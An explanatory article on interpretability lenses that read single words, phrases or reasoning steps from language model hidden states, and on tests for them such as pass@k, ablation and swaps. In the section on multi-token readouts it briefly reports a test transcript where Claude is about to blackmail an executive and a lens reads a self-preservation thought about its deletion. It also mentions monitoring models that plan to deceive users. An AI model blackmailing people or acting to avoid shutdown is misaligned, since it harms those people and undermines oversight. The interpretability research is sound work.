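# Reading several tokens, or a chain of reasoning, from a language model's hidden states, and testing the result

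## How a readout turns a hidden state into single words

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Between input and output, it holds long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. Researchers in interpretability, the field of AI research that studies what goes on inside such models, have developed methods called lenses that translate these numbers into words. The simplest lenses return a ranked list of single words or word fragments. Harder versions are meant to recover whole phrases, text the model has yet to produce, or the steps of a calculation that the model completes without writing them down. Much of their mathematics and many of their tests come from the single-word lenses.

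### From text to numbers and back

A model splits text into tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257. For every token of the input, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and sends it through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. Inside a layer, attention blocks carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and MLP blocks (small neural networks) process the vector at each position on its own.

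Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is called an activation, or hidden state, and is usually written h.

After the last layer, the model normalises the final hidden state, which means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row by the state, number by number, and adding up the products gives that token's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

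### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried applying that last step too early. The post *interpreting GPT* took hidden states from the middle of GPT-2 and treated them as if they had come from the final layer. This is the logit lens ("logit" is another word for a token's score):

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The guesses often made sense. After "GPT-3, an", those at intermediate layers included "enormous" and "massive", and after "model with 175" they included "million". Guesses at very early layers tended to be nonsense.

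Applying W_U to a middle state is not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate all its vectors at each layer and still compute exactly the same output, but W_U would then turn the middle states into gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested that the method can work because layers only add to the stream, so training tends to settle on the same coordinates throughout. The coordinates do stay roughly the same near the top of a model, but less so further down.

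*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to correct for the drift by training a translator for each layer. The translator is an affine map, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, the bias. Training adjusts the translator so that unembedding the translated state gives a distribution close to the model's final one. On models of up to 20 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), this tuned lens predicted the output better and more reliably than the logit lens.

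Training a lens to match the model's final output is an odd choice for someone who wants to see the model's intermediate steps. To complete the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" with "red", the model presumably has to work out Mars, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Such a concept is called a latent intermediate. This training penalizes the lens whenever it fails to show red and gives it no credit for showing Mars.

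### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a lens based on cause and effect, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

Suppose we add a tiny vector δ to the hidden state h at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state at position t and, because attention carries information forward, at later positions t′. If δ is small enough, each shift is δ multiplied by a matrix called the Jacobian. The matrix's entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i of the final state changes when number j of h changes.

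A Jacobian from one prompt mixes two things: the general tendency of a direction in h to bring some word about, and whatever use the model happens to be making of it in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency, so they averaged:

J = average, over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t, of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Each layer has its own J, which stands in for all the layers above it. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the readout is the logit lens. The highest-ranked tokens are those that the activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to output now or later. Because W_U has rows only for single tokens, a concept whose name takes several tokens has no entry of its own in the ranking.

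In a toy model, hidden states have two numbers, the vocabulary has three words, and we ignore normalisation. Suppose h = (0, 2) in the middle of this model. J swaps the two coordinates, so J h = (2, 0).

| Word | Row of W_U | Logit lens score | Logit lens probability | J-lens score | J-lens probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | 0 | 9% | 2 | 67% |
| eight | (0, 1) | 2 | 67% | 0 | 9% |
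| web | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 24% | 1 | 24% |

The logit lens ranks "eight" first because the second coordinate means "eight" at the final layer, but at this layer it leads to "spider". If the prompt had asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, "eight" would have looked right because it is the correct answer, but it would still have been the wrong description of this hidden state.

The words "or later" matter as much as the change of coordinates. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why in his part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves many facts about him at the token "Jordan", including his link to basketball. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the very next token but likely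 to appear later. Nanda interprets the original paper's tests as showing that a J-lens restricted to the current position is only mildly better than the logit lens at recovering intermediates, and that the rest of the gain comes from including later positions.

Fitting J takes one forward pass per prompt and then one backward pass for each number in the hidden state. Each backward pass yields one row of J, for all layers at once. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling a model's training data, though fitting on just ten already beat both older lenses. After fitting, each readout takes one extra matrix multiplication. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default target is the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the reference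 code sums over later positions where the formula averages, and that it skips the first 16 positions of every prompt, where activations have unusual statistics. The summing is mostly harmless, because with prompts of equal length and equal weight for every pair of positions, it changes only the overall scale of J, which normalisation removes.

The averaging itself is a more serious matter. An average of many matrices need not resemble any one of them, and Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, found that in four open models it does not. They worked out what survives. For a direction v of length one, the size of J v is a product of three factors:

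size of J v = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The factor a(v) is the average strength of the direction's effect on the late layers. The other two factors, each between 0 and 1, measure how much of the effect remains after averaging over later token positions (ρ_τ) and then over contexts (ρ_c). If a direction pushes towards a word in half of all contexts and equally hard away from it in the other half, ρ_c = 0 and the J-lens cannot detect the direction, however much the model relies on it. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process familiar features differently. So a word's absence from a J-lens readout is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

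### Three tests: pass@k, ablation and the swap

A readout could produce readable lists of words that have little to do with the model's computation. Gurnee and colleagues used three procedures to check for this, and later work on lenses has reused them.

The first is pass@k. The tester writes prompts whose latent intermediate is known beforehand, picks one token position in each, and applies the lens there at every layer. An intermediate counts as recovered if it appears among the top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of intermediates recovered. In the toy case, the J-lens recovers "spider" at k = 1. The logit lens recovers it only at k = 3, which any lens would do because the vocabulary has three words. Counting a match at any layer makes the test lenient, since with 25 layers and k = 10 the right word can appear in any of 250 places. To avoid depending on one choice of k, Gurnee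 and colleagues computed the score over a range of values and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first gets 1.

Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on the direction that the lens has found. Every token has a lens vector at each layer, which is its row in the matrix W_U J. For "spider" in the toy case, this vector is (0, 1). The tester removes the part of h that lies along this vector, runs the rest of the model, and measures how far the output distribution has moved using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Removing "spider" from (0, 2) leaves (0, 0), and the J-lens then gives each of the three words a probability of one third.

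Ablation can also have a large effect because it has broken something in the model. The swap test is harder to pass by accident, because the model has to give a particular new answer. The tester takes the lens vectors for a source word and a target word, works out how much of each is in h, and exchanges the two amounts, leaving the part of h perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. In the toy case, the vector for "eight" is (1, 0), so h contains 2 of "spider" and 0 of "eight". After the exchange, h is (2, 0), and the J-lens ranks "eight" first. On a real model, the tester would exchange two intermediates, such as "spider" and "ant", and check whether the answer about legs changes from eight to six. If it does, the later layers were using the two directions as their labels suggest.

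### The best predictor was the worst reader

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, all with single-token intermediates. The sets covered multi-hop questions like the one about Mars, foreign-language prompts that the model handles through an English word, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming couplets, misspelled words, and short passages that evoke a concept without naming it.

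The J-lens recovered more intermediates than the logit lens or the tuned lens on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the multi-hop questions and the evocative passages and substantial on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the couplets and the evocative passages. In intervention tests on multi-hop questions, ablating J-lens directions moved the output about twice as far as ablating those of either other lens, and swaps along J-lens directions changed the answer more often in all three sizes of Claude that the team tried.

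They then scored the lenses on agreement with the model's own next-token prediction, and the ranking reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, while the J-lens was worst, behind even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network.

The Mars prompt shows how both results can hold. On a depth scale from 0 at the bottom of the model to 100 at the top, the tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards. The J-lens gives "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens has learned to infer from early signs what kind of token the answer will be, and it fills its list with likely tokens of that kind. "Mars" appears in the list at some layers, but ranks below the candidate answers. In the couplets and the evocative passages, the next token at the chosen position is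 a line break or a full stop, so a lens that favours the next token reveals very little. In the lowest third of the model, nearly all the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from its bias, which is the same for every input, so the improvement there has almost nothing to do with the hidden state.

Nanda explains the difference by what each method estimates. Regression methods, such as the tuned lens, predict what the final layer will probably contain given a state like this one, so the prediction includes everything the later layers will work out. A Jacobian estimates what the model would become more likely to output if this state contained slightly more of some concept. The change is too small to set off further processing, so the estimate stays closer to what is already in the state.

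The comparison is limited because the team that invented the J-lens wrote the prompts and chose the side-by-side examples to show where the other two lenses fail. But three different kinds of measurement agree, including the swap, in which a lens gets no credit for producing an evocative list of words.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens also returns mostly noise. Perhaps the early layers hold nothing that words could describe, or perhaps the gradients have picked up too many errors by the time they reach those layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* argues for the second explanation. The R-lens keeps the averaging and the readout formula and changes only the backward pass, following a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant, and does the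 same with the curved part of each activation function, so that the function behaves like a plain multiplication. Where an MLP block multiplies two signals together, it splits the credit evenly between them instead of giving each the full amount. With these changes, the resulting matrix is no longer a true average of derivatives, so it describes the effect of a small nudge only approximately.

Intermediate concepts do appear at earlier layers with the R-lens than with the J-lens. With a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" on the token "sushi" at layer 2, and the J-lens first shows it at layer 14. On "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranks it below 1,000. Few concepts appear only with the R-lens, since most persist into later layers, where the J-lens eventually shows them too. The R-lens is therefore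 mainly useful for seeing when a concept arises. Its score is also stricter than the original one, because it measures pass@10 at each layer separately and averages over layers. On that score, the R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its lead grew with model size, up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters. In an ablation test on 30 multi-hop questions, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens or logit lens directions in nearly every model, which is hard to explain if the early readouts don't reflect anything the model uses.

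Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, went after another source of noise. The J-lens gives every token position in the fitting text equal weight, and some positions contribute very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters of similar ones, eight of them in the version that Petrowitsch and colleagues describe. It averages the Jacobian within each cluster and adds up the results with a learned weight for each:

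J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The weights are fitted on practice questions so that the lens reads out the known intermediate answer. For example, if a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should read out "heart". In effect, the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens backward pass and filters out tokens that keep appearing for no good reason. The result is one matrix per layer, which takes as little compute to apply as the original.

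Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens surfaces intermediates more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings at a lab meeting. The comparison with the J-lens also calls for care because the J-lens uses no labelled examples, while the J++ lens gets its weights from training on questions with known intermediates, the same general kind of question used to compare the two lenses.

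### Replications on other models

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens and skipped the first four tokens of each. They also had to write new test questions that were easy enough for this weaker model.

The results were mixed. The foreign-language set replicated on both readouts and swaps, and the misspelling set also replicated. Scores on the evocative passages were poor, but Nanda counts that set as a success because the test accepted only one right word and related words ranked far above the rest. Couplets and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimenter error or because the model is less capable. On the multi-hop questions, swapping the intermediate changed the answer, but swapping the answer's own direction always worked better.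 If a model represents France and Paris as the same "Frenchness" plus a marker for country or capital, then swapping France for another country also shifts Paris directly, so a successful swap no longer shows that the model reasoned in two steps. Nanda does not think such a shared representation explains Gurnee and colleagues' result in Claude, because they found that intermediate swaps were clearly more effective at the relevant layers. He suspects that his own questions were too easy. He accepts that the J-lens works better than the logit lens, and he expects it to be better at suggesting hypotheses about a model than at confirming them.

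The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in an independent test on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million), which measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens ranked that token lower at all 11 layers of the small model. On the medium model, it ranked the token higher at only one layer of 23, where the difference was negligible (about rank 220 against 221). A coding mistake seems unlikely, since the J-lens code reproduced the logit lens exactly when J was the identity matrix, and its gradients matched direct measurements.

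A lack of fitting data does not explain why the GPT-2 lens lost. The first lens was fitted on 30 sequences, and refitting it on 150, six times as many as Nanda needed, changed almost nothing. Leaving out more of the opening tokens in each sequence helped a good deal in the early layers, but the lens still did not win at any of them.

Model size differs far more. Qwen 3.6 27B is about 76 times as large as GPT-2 medium, and the R-lens results also show an advantage that grows with scale. Yet size alone cannot explain the difference. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, tested a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and the J-lens still scored higher on the two hardest sets, with 0.039 against 0.031 on couplets and 0.053 against 0.003 on evocative passages. Those scores are so close to zero that they show little except that the ranking did not reverse.

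The tests also differed, which explains part of the disagreement. The main GPT-2 test measured next-token prediction, the one comparison that the J-lens also lost in Claude. Nobody tested GPT-2 on prompts with known intermediates. A second GPT-2 test is harder to dismiss because it scored the lenses on the tokens one to five places further on, where the J-lens should do well. The J-lens lost there too, and on the medium model the gap tended to widen with distance. Separate measurements on GPT-2 medium may explain these losses. A few directions in J amplify their input about ten times as strongly as the plain residual stream does, and they favour grammar and punctuation over content. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J repaired most of the damage, but it also moves the J-lens part of the way back to the logit lens, so the convergence in scores is unsurprising.

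Ranks can also mislead when a lens predicts mostly filler. When the GPT-2 tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the J-lens began to win at 7 of 11 layers, but it did so by predicting commas, spaces and other filler, with only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts. For a lens fitted to a new model, Nanda recommends using questions that the model can answer without writing out its steps, and reading a sample of the readouts as well as the scores.

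## What a multi-token readout should report and why it is hard to build

A lens that returns more than one token could be reporting several different things. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2, and they applied the J-lens at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly". At early layers, the top tokens included "arithmetic" and "math". "Nine" appeared at higher layers, followed by "seven". In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", which completes the word.

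If a lens could return whole phrases at the token "ook", three answers with no words in common would all be correct, depending on what the user wanted to read. The upcoming text would be "edly on the wall", the concept represented at that moment would have a name such as "mental arithmetic", and the model's reasoning steps would be 3² = 9 followed by 9 − 2 = 7.

### Upcoming text, held concepts and reasoning steps

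A lens can do well on one of these targets and badly on another. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues predicts the next token best but usually misses the intermediates, while the J-lens does the reverse.

The J-lens can recover a sequence of steps if each step has a single-token name. To complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers are missing from the J-lens readout in roughly the first third of the model, and then they rise in rank together. The number 21 reaches first place around layer 71, on a scale from 0 to 100, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 gets there only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to test which ones affect the answer.

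The same lens fails on a single long word. In a test transcript where Claude is about to blackmail an executive, the J-lens returns the fragments "black" and "ext" (presumably the start of "extortion"). Gurnee and colleagues also built a template lens, which gets a direction for a word by averaging activations from passages that lead up to it. This lens returns "blackmail" in full, but it predicts upcoming text poorly. Even when the next word is in its vocabulary, the lens ranks it in the top ten only 67% of the time.

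One lens can also switch between targets without any sign in its output that it has done so. The same team's oracle lens generates short phrases, and after "for k" in a piece of code it returned ", v in list(d.items()", the likely continuation. In the blackmail transcript, at the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system will be wiped, it returned "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers sampled continuations from the model at that point, they got only text like "2 hours ago". A tester who scored the oracle lens on upcoming text would mark the deletion phrase as an error, although it may be the more informative of the two readouts.

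### Names that break into fragments

Whether a name splits into several tokens depends on which tokens the model's vocabulary happens to include. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, and Nanda's team found single Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean", a phrase that takes several tokens in English. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears in the J-lens as two separate tokens, "prompt" and "injection", so the reader has to notice that they form one term.

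Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect of length with 126 multi-hop prompts whose intermediates were one to four tokens long. The J-lens identified single-token intermediates well but did sharply worse as they got longer, while the template lens performed about the same at every length. Averaging the J-lens scores of a word's tokens did not help.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, explain why such averages fail. "Black hole" and "black coffee" share a first token, so the first token alone is not enough to distinguish them, and averaging the token vectors gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector. They also tested averaging on 500 single-token words, whose correct vectors they knew. They split each word in two ("airport" into "air" and "port"), averaged the vectors of the pieces, and looked for the word whose J-lens vector best matched the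 average. This was the right word in only 23% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

A reader can often guess the rest of a fragment when the context allows only one answer. When Gong and colleagues gave five models the original prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the name exactly 89.9% of the time. Those prompts were riddles with one answer, such as one about an object whose gravity is too strong for light to escape. A model that sees the riddle and the word "black" can write "hole" without any help from the activation. Real transcripts rarely limit the possible completions that much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, gives the example of a lone "photo" in a J-lens readout, which could be the start of "photoperiodism" or of many other words.

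### Why the gradient does not extend to phrases

An obvious remedy would be to give each phrase its own J-lens vector by measuring how a nudge to the hidden state changes the probability of the whole phrase. That probability is a product:

P(black, mail | text) = P(black | text) × P(mail | text, black)

The second factor is the difficult one because computing it, or its gradient, requires appending "black" to the text and running the model again.

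For example, suppose two hidden states both give "black" a probability of 0.1 as the next token. Once "black" is in the text, the first state leads to "mail" with probability 0.9 and the second to "hole" with probability 0.9. "Blackmail" then has a probability of 0.09 in the first case and close to zero in the second, but the probability of "black" as the next token does not distinguish the two.

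For single tokens, one set of backward passes is enough for the whole vocabulary, because W_U turns the same matrix J into a vector for every token. Phrases have no equivalent of W_U. The final state after "black" differs from the final state after "prompt", so each phrase opening needs its own runs, averaged over many contexts.

J includes effects on later positions, such as the one where "mail" would appear, but only as they occur in the small sample of text used for fitting, and most phrases never occur there. A high score for "mail" also doesn't depend on "black" having come just before it.

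### Too many phrases to score

Even with a fast way to score a phrase, there would be too many phrases to score them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens yields 10¹⁰ two-token strings and 10²⁰ four-token strings. At a billion scores a second, scoring all the two-token strings would take ten seconds, but scoring all the four-token strings would take more than 3,000 years.

Nearly all of those strings are nonsense, so one option is to list sensible phrases in advance. Gong and colleagues gave the template lens a list of 38,400 concepts, three times its usual size, and tried it on 2,400 riddle prompts. The list contained the right answer for only 25.7% of the prompts.

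Their own method generates candidates for each prompt and then scores them against the activation. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates, the method ranked it in the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the underlying lens. When the method had to find the answer itself, this fell to 23% to 62%. Both results are generous because they count a prompt as a success if the method succeeds at any of the model's middle layers, but the gap between them shows that the candidate search causes more failures than the scoring.

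### Words without relations

Even if every concept had a single-token name, a J-lens readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" would not show how the three relate. The reader infers "a spider has eight legs" from general knowledge, which is not always enough. For example, a plan by the model to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a plan by the user to deceive the model, and anyone monitoring an AI system would want to know which of the two the model represents.

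In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the part of an activation that the J-lens can read contains this information. They wrote 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying who acted on whom, who was mentioned first and how the sentence was built. For each activation, they found the closest match that could be made by adding together a few J-lens vectors with positive weights. This match is the J-space component, and the rest of the activation is the remainder. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each part to tell whether a given person was doing the action or receiving it.

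At the end of the sentence, the probe was right 97% to 99% of the time on the full activation and 95% to 98% on the remainder. On the J-space component, it was right 57% to 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It did slightly better, at 59% to 64%, on a random slice of the activation with the same number of dimensions. More flexible classifiers did not close the gap.

The probe's high scores did not carry over to new people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained it on two pairs of people and tested it on a third, accuracy on the full activation fell to 28%, well below chance, so the probe had not found a general marker for "the one who acts". The J-space component can also matter. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at the word for the person cut accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions did almost no harm. The other two models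 showed no such specific damage. The team also tried to change the roles by editing the activations and found no effect, but this result means little because the check on the editing method failed in all three models.

For someone building a lens, the probe results matter more than the unsettled question of what the model uses. A method that strings J-lens words into a sentence would have to get the relation between them from another source. If it fills in the relation based on the prompt or on what is usual, a wrong sentence will read as well as a correct one.

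### Short horizons and sparse concepts

The order of words is missing from J-lens readouts for a related reason, which a mathematical analysis makes clearer. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ask what quantity the J-lens estimates. Their answer is the average of the model's final states from the current position onwards:

f(h) = average, over positions t′ ≥ t, of h(final, t′)

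J is the average slope of this function. If activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and f depended on h alone, a result called Stein's lemma would make J equal to the slope of the best straight-line fit:

J = Cov(f(h), h) × Cov(h)⁻¹

Cov is covariance, which measures how much quantities vary together. Under those conditions, Nanda's contrast between Jacobians and regression would disappear for any lens fitted to the same target. Gurnee and colleagues, who use the lemma to motivate the template lens, point out that neither condition holds exactly. Yan and colleagues measured the resulting error in Qwen3-8B and found that it shrinks in layers closer to the output, which may also explain the noise in early J-lens readouts.

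Because f is defined as an average of final states, it loses their order. The average is the same whether the next two final states stand for "black" then "mail" or "mail" then "black". Even a perfect estimate of f would therefore give a weighted set of words, not a sequence. Reading out text in order requires a separate estimate for each position ahead.

The average also hides large differences between positions. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position t affects each later position t′:

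E(t, t′) = ‖∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)‖²

A small share of position pairs accounted for most of the total, and the strong pairs fell into two patterns. In the first, which Yan and colleagues call the short horizon, t′ is at or next to t, and the hidden state mainly helps predict the next token. In the second, a few positions influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues associate these positions with sparse concepts, and they write J as roughly the sum of two parts, one for each pattern.

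If the parts were separate, deleting the short-horizon pairs would leave a pure concept lens. They tested this by building lenses from different subsets of pairs and scoring each lens in two ways. The next-token score is the number of consecutive layers, counting down from the top, at which the lens ranks the true next token first. The concept score is the number of combinations of layer and position at which the known intermediate is in the lens's top ten. Both scores are averages over the six kinds of prompt that Gurnee and colleagues used.

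| Position pairs used to build the lens | Next-token score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| All except t′ = t | 0.63 | 15.02 |
| Only t′ = t | 1.00 | 17.07 |

Deleting the pairs with t′ = t lowered the concept score by a fifth, while using only those pairs kept 91% of it. So splitting the pairs this way shows where the influence lies but does not separate next-token predictions from concepts. Keeping only the strongest pairs improved both scores, which suggests that much of the average is noise. Yan and colleagues call the work unfinished, and the results come from one model with 8 billion parameters. If the pattern holds in other models, estimates for three or four tokens ahead will have a much weaker signal than those for the next token, except at the few positions that influence tokens far ahead.

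### Six criteria for a good readout

These obstacles suggest six criteria for a successful lens. The table lists each criterion with a check for it and a bad lens that would still pass that check.

| Criterion | Check | A bad lens that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Names the content in full | Look for the known phrase among the top k entries | One that guesses the phrase from the prompt |
| Needs no list of candidates | Test it on phrases that nobody supplied | One that invents fluent phrases |
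| Says more than the visible text does | Compare it with a reader who sees only the text | One that picks up the model's answer but none of the steps |
| Names what the model uses | Swap the concept and see whether the answer changes to match | One that works only for single tokens |
| Stays silent when the content is absent | Run matched prompts without the content | One that never reports anything |
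| Is affordable | Count the computing time | The logit lens |

Whether the model uses a concept has to be checked case by case, because the same word can affect the output on one task and not on another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whatever the task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

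*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more worrying case, in which Llama-3.1-8B adopts or rejects a value shown to it during an arithmetic task. The J-lens readout at the relevant position included "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", which look like signs of the decision. Swapping the J-lens-readable part of the activation between a run that adopted the value and one that rejected it left the acceptance rate at 45% to 47%. Swapping the rest of the activation reduced it to zero, which is the full effect. The decision therefore depended on the part of the activation that the J-lens could not read, even though the words in the readout were relevant to it.

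A ranked list can't easily report nothing, since some entry always comes first, but a tester can check whether a concept drops down the ranking when it should. Gong and colleagues put the same phrase in a sarcastic and a sincere conversation, and "humour or irony" ranked 3rd in the sarcastic one and 4,930th in the sincere one. The template lens has trouble with this kind of check because a small set of words repeatedly appears near the top of its readouts for unrelated transcripts.

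Meeting the other criteria tends to take more computing time and money. Gong and colleagues estimate that the template lens takes 20 to 30 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, plus $1,500 to $2,000 in fees for generating text. They estimate that the oracle lens, which doesn't use the fixed list, takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours for a single layer. Their estimate for their own method is 0.1 hours for 52 layers, but that assumes someone has already fitted a J-lens or R-lens, and they have an interest in their method comparing well.

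No single score covers all six criteria, because a score that tracks one can be unaffected by another, or even fall when the other is met. Pass@k gives a lens credit for including the right phrase but doesn't penalize the false ones around it. It also requires the tester to know what the model computed, and Gong and colleagues warn that a model may solve a riddle without representing the expected intermediate. A swap needs a direction for the concept, which a lens that writes free text may not provide.

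Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that can be rebuilt from a description. Measuring it requires no known answers, but it weights each part of an activation by its size. When Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts, the J-space component held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that component put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. A lens could therefore describe most of an activation accurately but omit the part that determines the model's answer.

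## Predicting several upcoming tokens from one hidden state

Upcoming text is the easiest of the three targets for a multi-token readout to test, because the model goes on to write the text that the prediction can be checked against. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to read upcoming text from a single hidden state. It used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", this model writes "New York City". A next-token lens should recover "New" from the hidden state at "in". Pal and colleagues wanted to know whether "York" and "City" could be recovered from the same state.

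### A linear map, a transplant and a learned prompt

Their simplest method extends the tuned lens to later tokens. They trained linear maps from the state at "in" to the final states at later positions, then applied the unembedding matrix as usual. A variant maps the state at "in" directly to a score for each token in the vocabulary. They fitted a separate map for each combination of layer and distance, using 100,000 positions from the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J.

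The second method copies the state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". At the chosen layer, the tester replaces the state of the prompt's last token with the state from "in" and lets the remaining layers run. If the model outputs "New", that information came from the copied state. To test for "York", the tester appends "New" to the unrelated prompt and continues the run, keeping the copied state in place. The model then computes the probability of the second token given the first, which a single set of token vectors cannot provide.

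An unrelated prompt may be a poor context for the transplanted hidden state. The third method therefore replaces the prompt's words with ten trained vectors, called a soft prompt, which need not correspond to real words. Training adjusts only these vectors, leaving the model frozen, to bring the output after the transplant as close as possible to the output of the original run. Each layer gets its own soft prompt.

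Pal and colleagues tested all the methods on 1,000 new positions. The table shows how often each method's top guess for the token two places ahead matched the model's, using states from layer 14. The final column is an average weighted by how common short and long tokens are in the test set.

| Method | Last token under 4 characters | Last token of 4 or more | All (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
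| Linear map to the vocabulary | 26.5% | 23.9% | 25% |
| Linear map to the later state | 24.9% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Transplant into a fixed prompt | 21.8% | 18.0% | 20% |
| Transplant into a learned prompt | 46.9% | 52.1% | 49% |

A bigram model, which guesses from how often one token follows another, scored 20.1%. At this layer, the fixed prompt did no better than the bigram model, the linear maps did only slightly better, and the learned prompt more than doubled the bigram score.

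### Why the middle layers did best

Accuracy on the next token peaks at the last layer, but the learned prompt predicts the token after that best at around layer 14. This is partly because later positions can draw on an earlier one only through the attention blocks above the transplant. A state inserted at layer 14 leaves 14 layers in which the position of "New" can use it, while a state inserted at the output of layer 28 leaves none. States from the earliest layers can be used in more layers, but they probably contain little information from the surrounding text.

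Unlike a linear map, the learned prompt can also use the frozen model's later layers. Pal and colleagues suggest that these layers hold stored knowledge needed to decode the later tokens. They built a visual tool that uses the method to show four predicted tokens for every layer and position. For "Marty McFly from", the state at "from" first yields places such as Australia and Boston, which could plausibly follow that word. References to a movie begin around layer 6, and at layer 25 the prediction is "Back to the Future". By layer 28 it is "Back future.", in which the next token is right but the rest of the title is garbled.

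### What the answer key leaves open

A tester can score forecasts at thousands of positions by comparing them with the model's own continuations, without writing questions, labelling data, or deciding what the model "really" represents. But a forecast can be correct for several reasons, and the score is the same for all of them.

Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so their test text was more predictable than average. The learned prompt's accuracy two tokens ahead was 26% where the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% where confidence was above 90%. Multi-token names do not explain the result, though, since accuracy on them was no higher than on other text.

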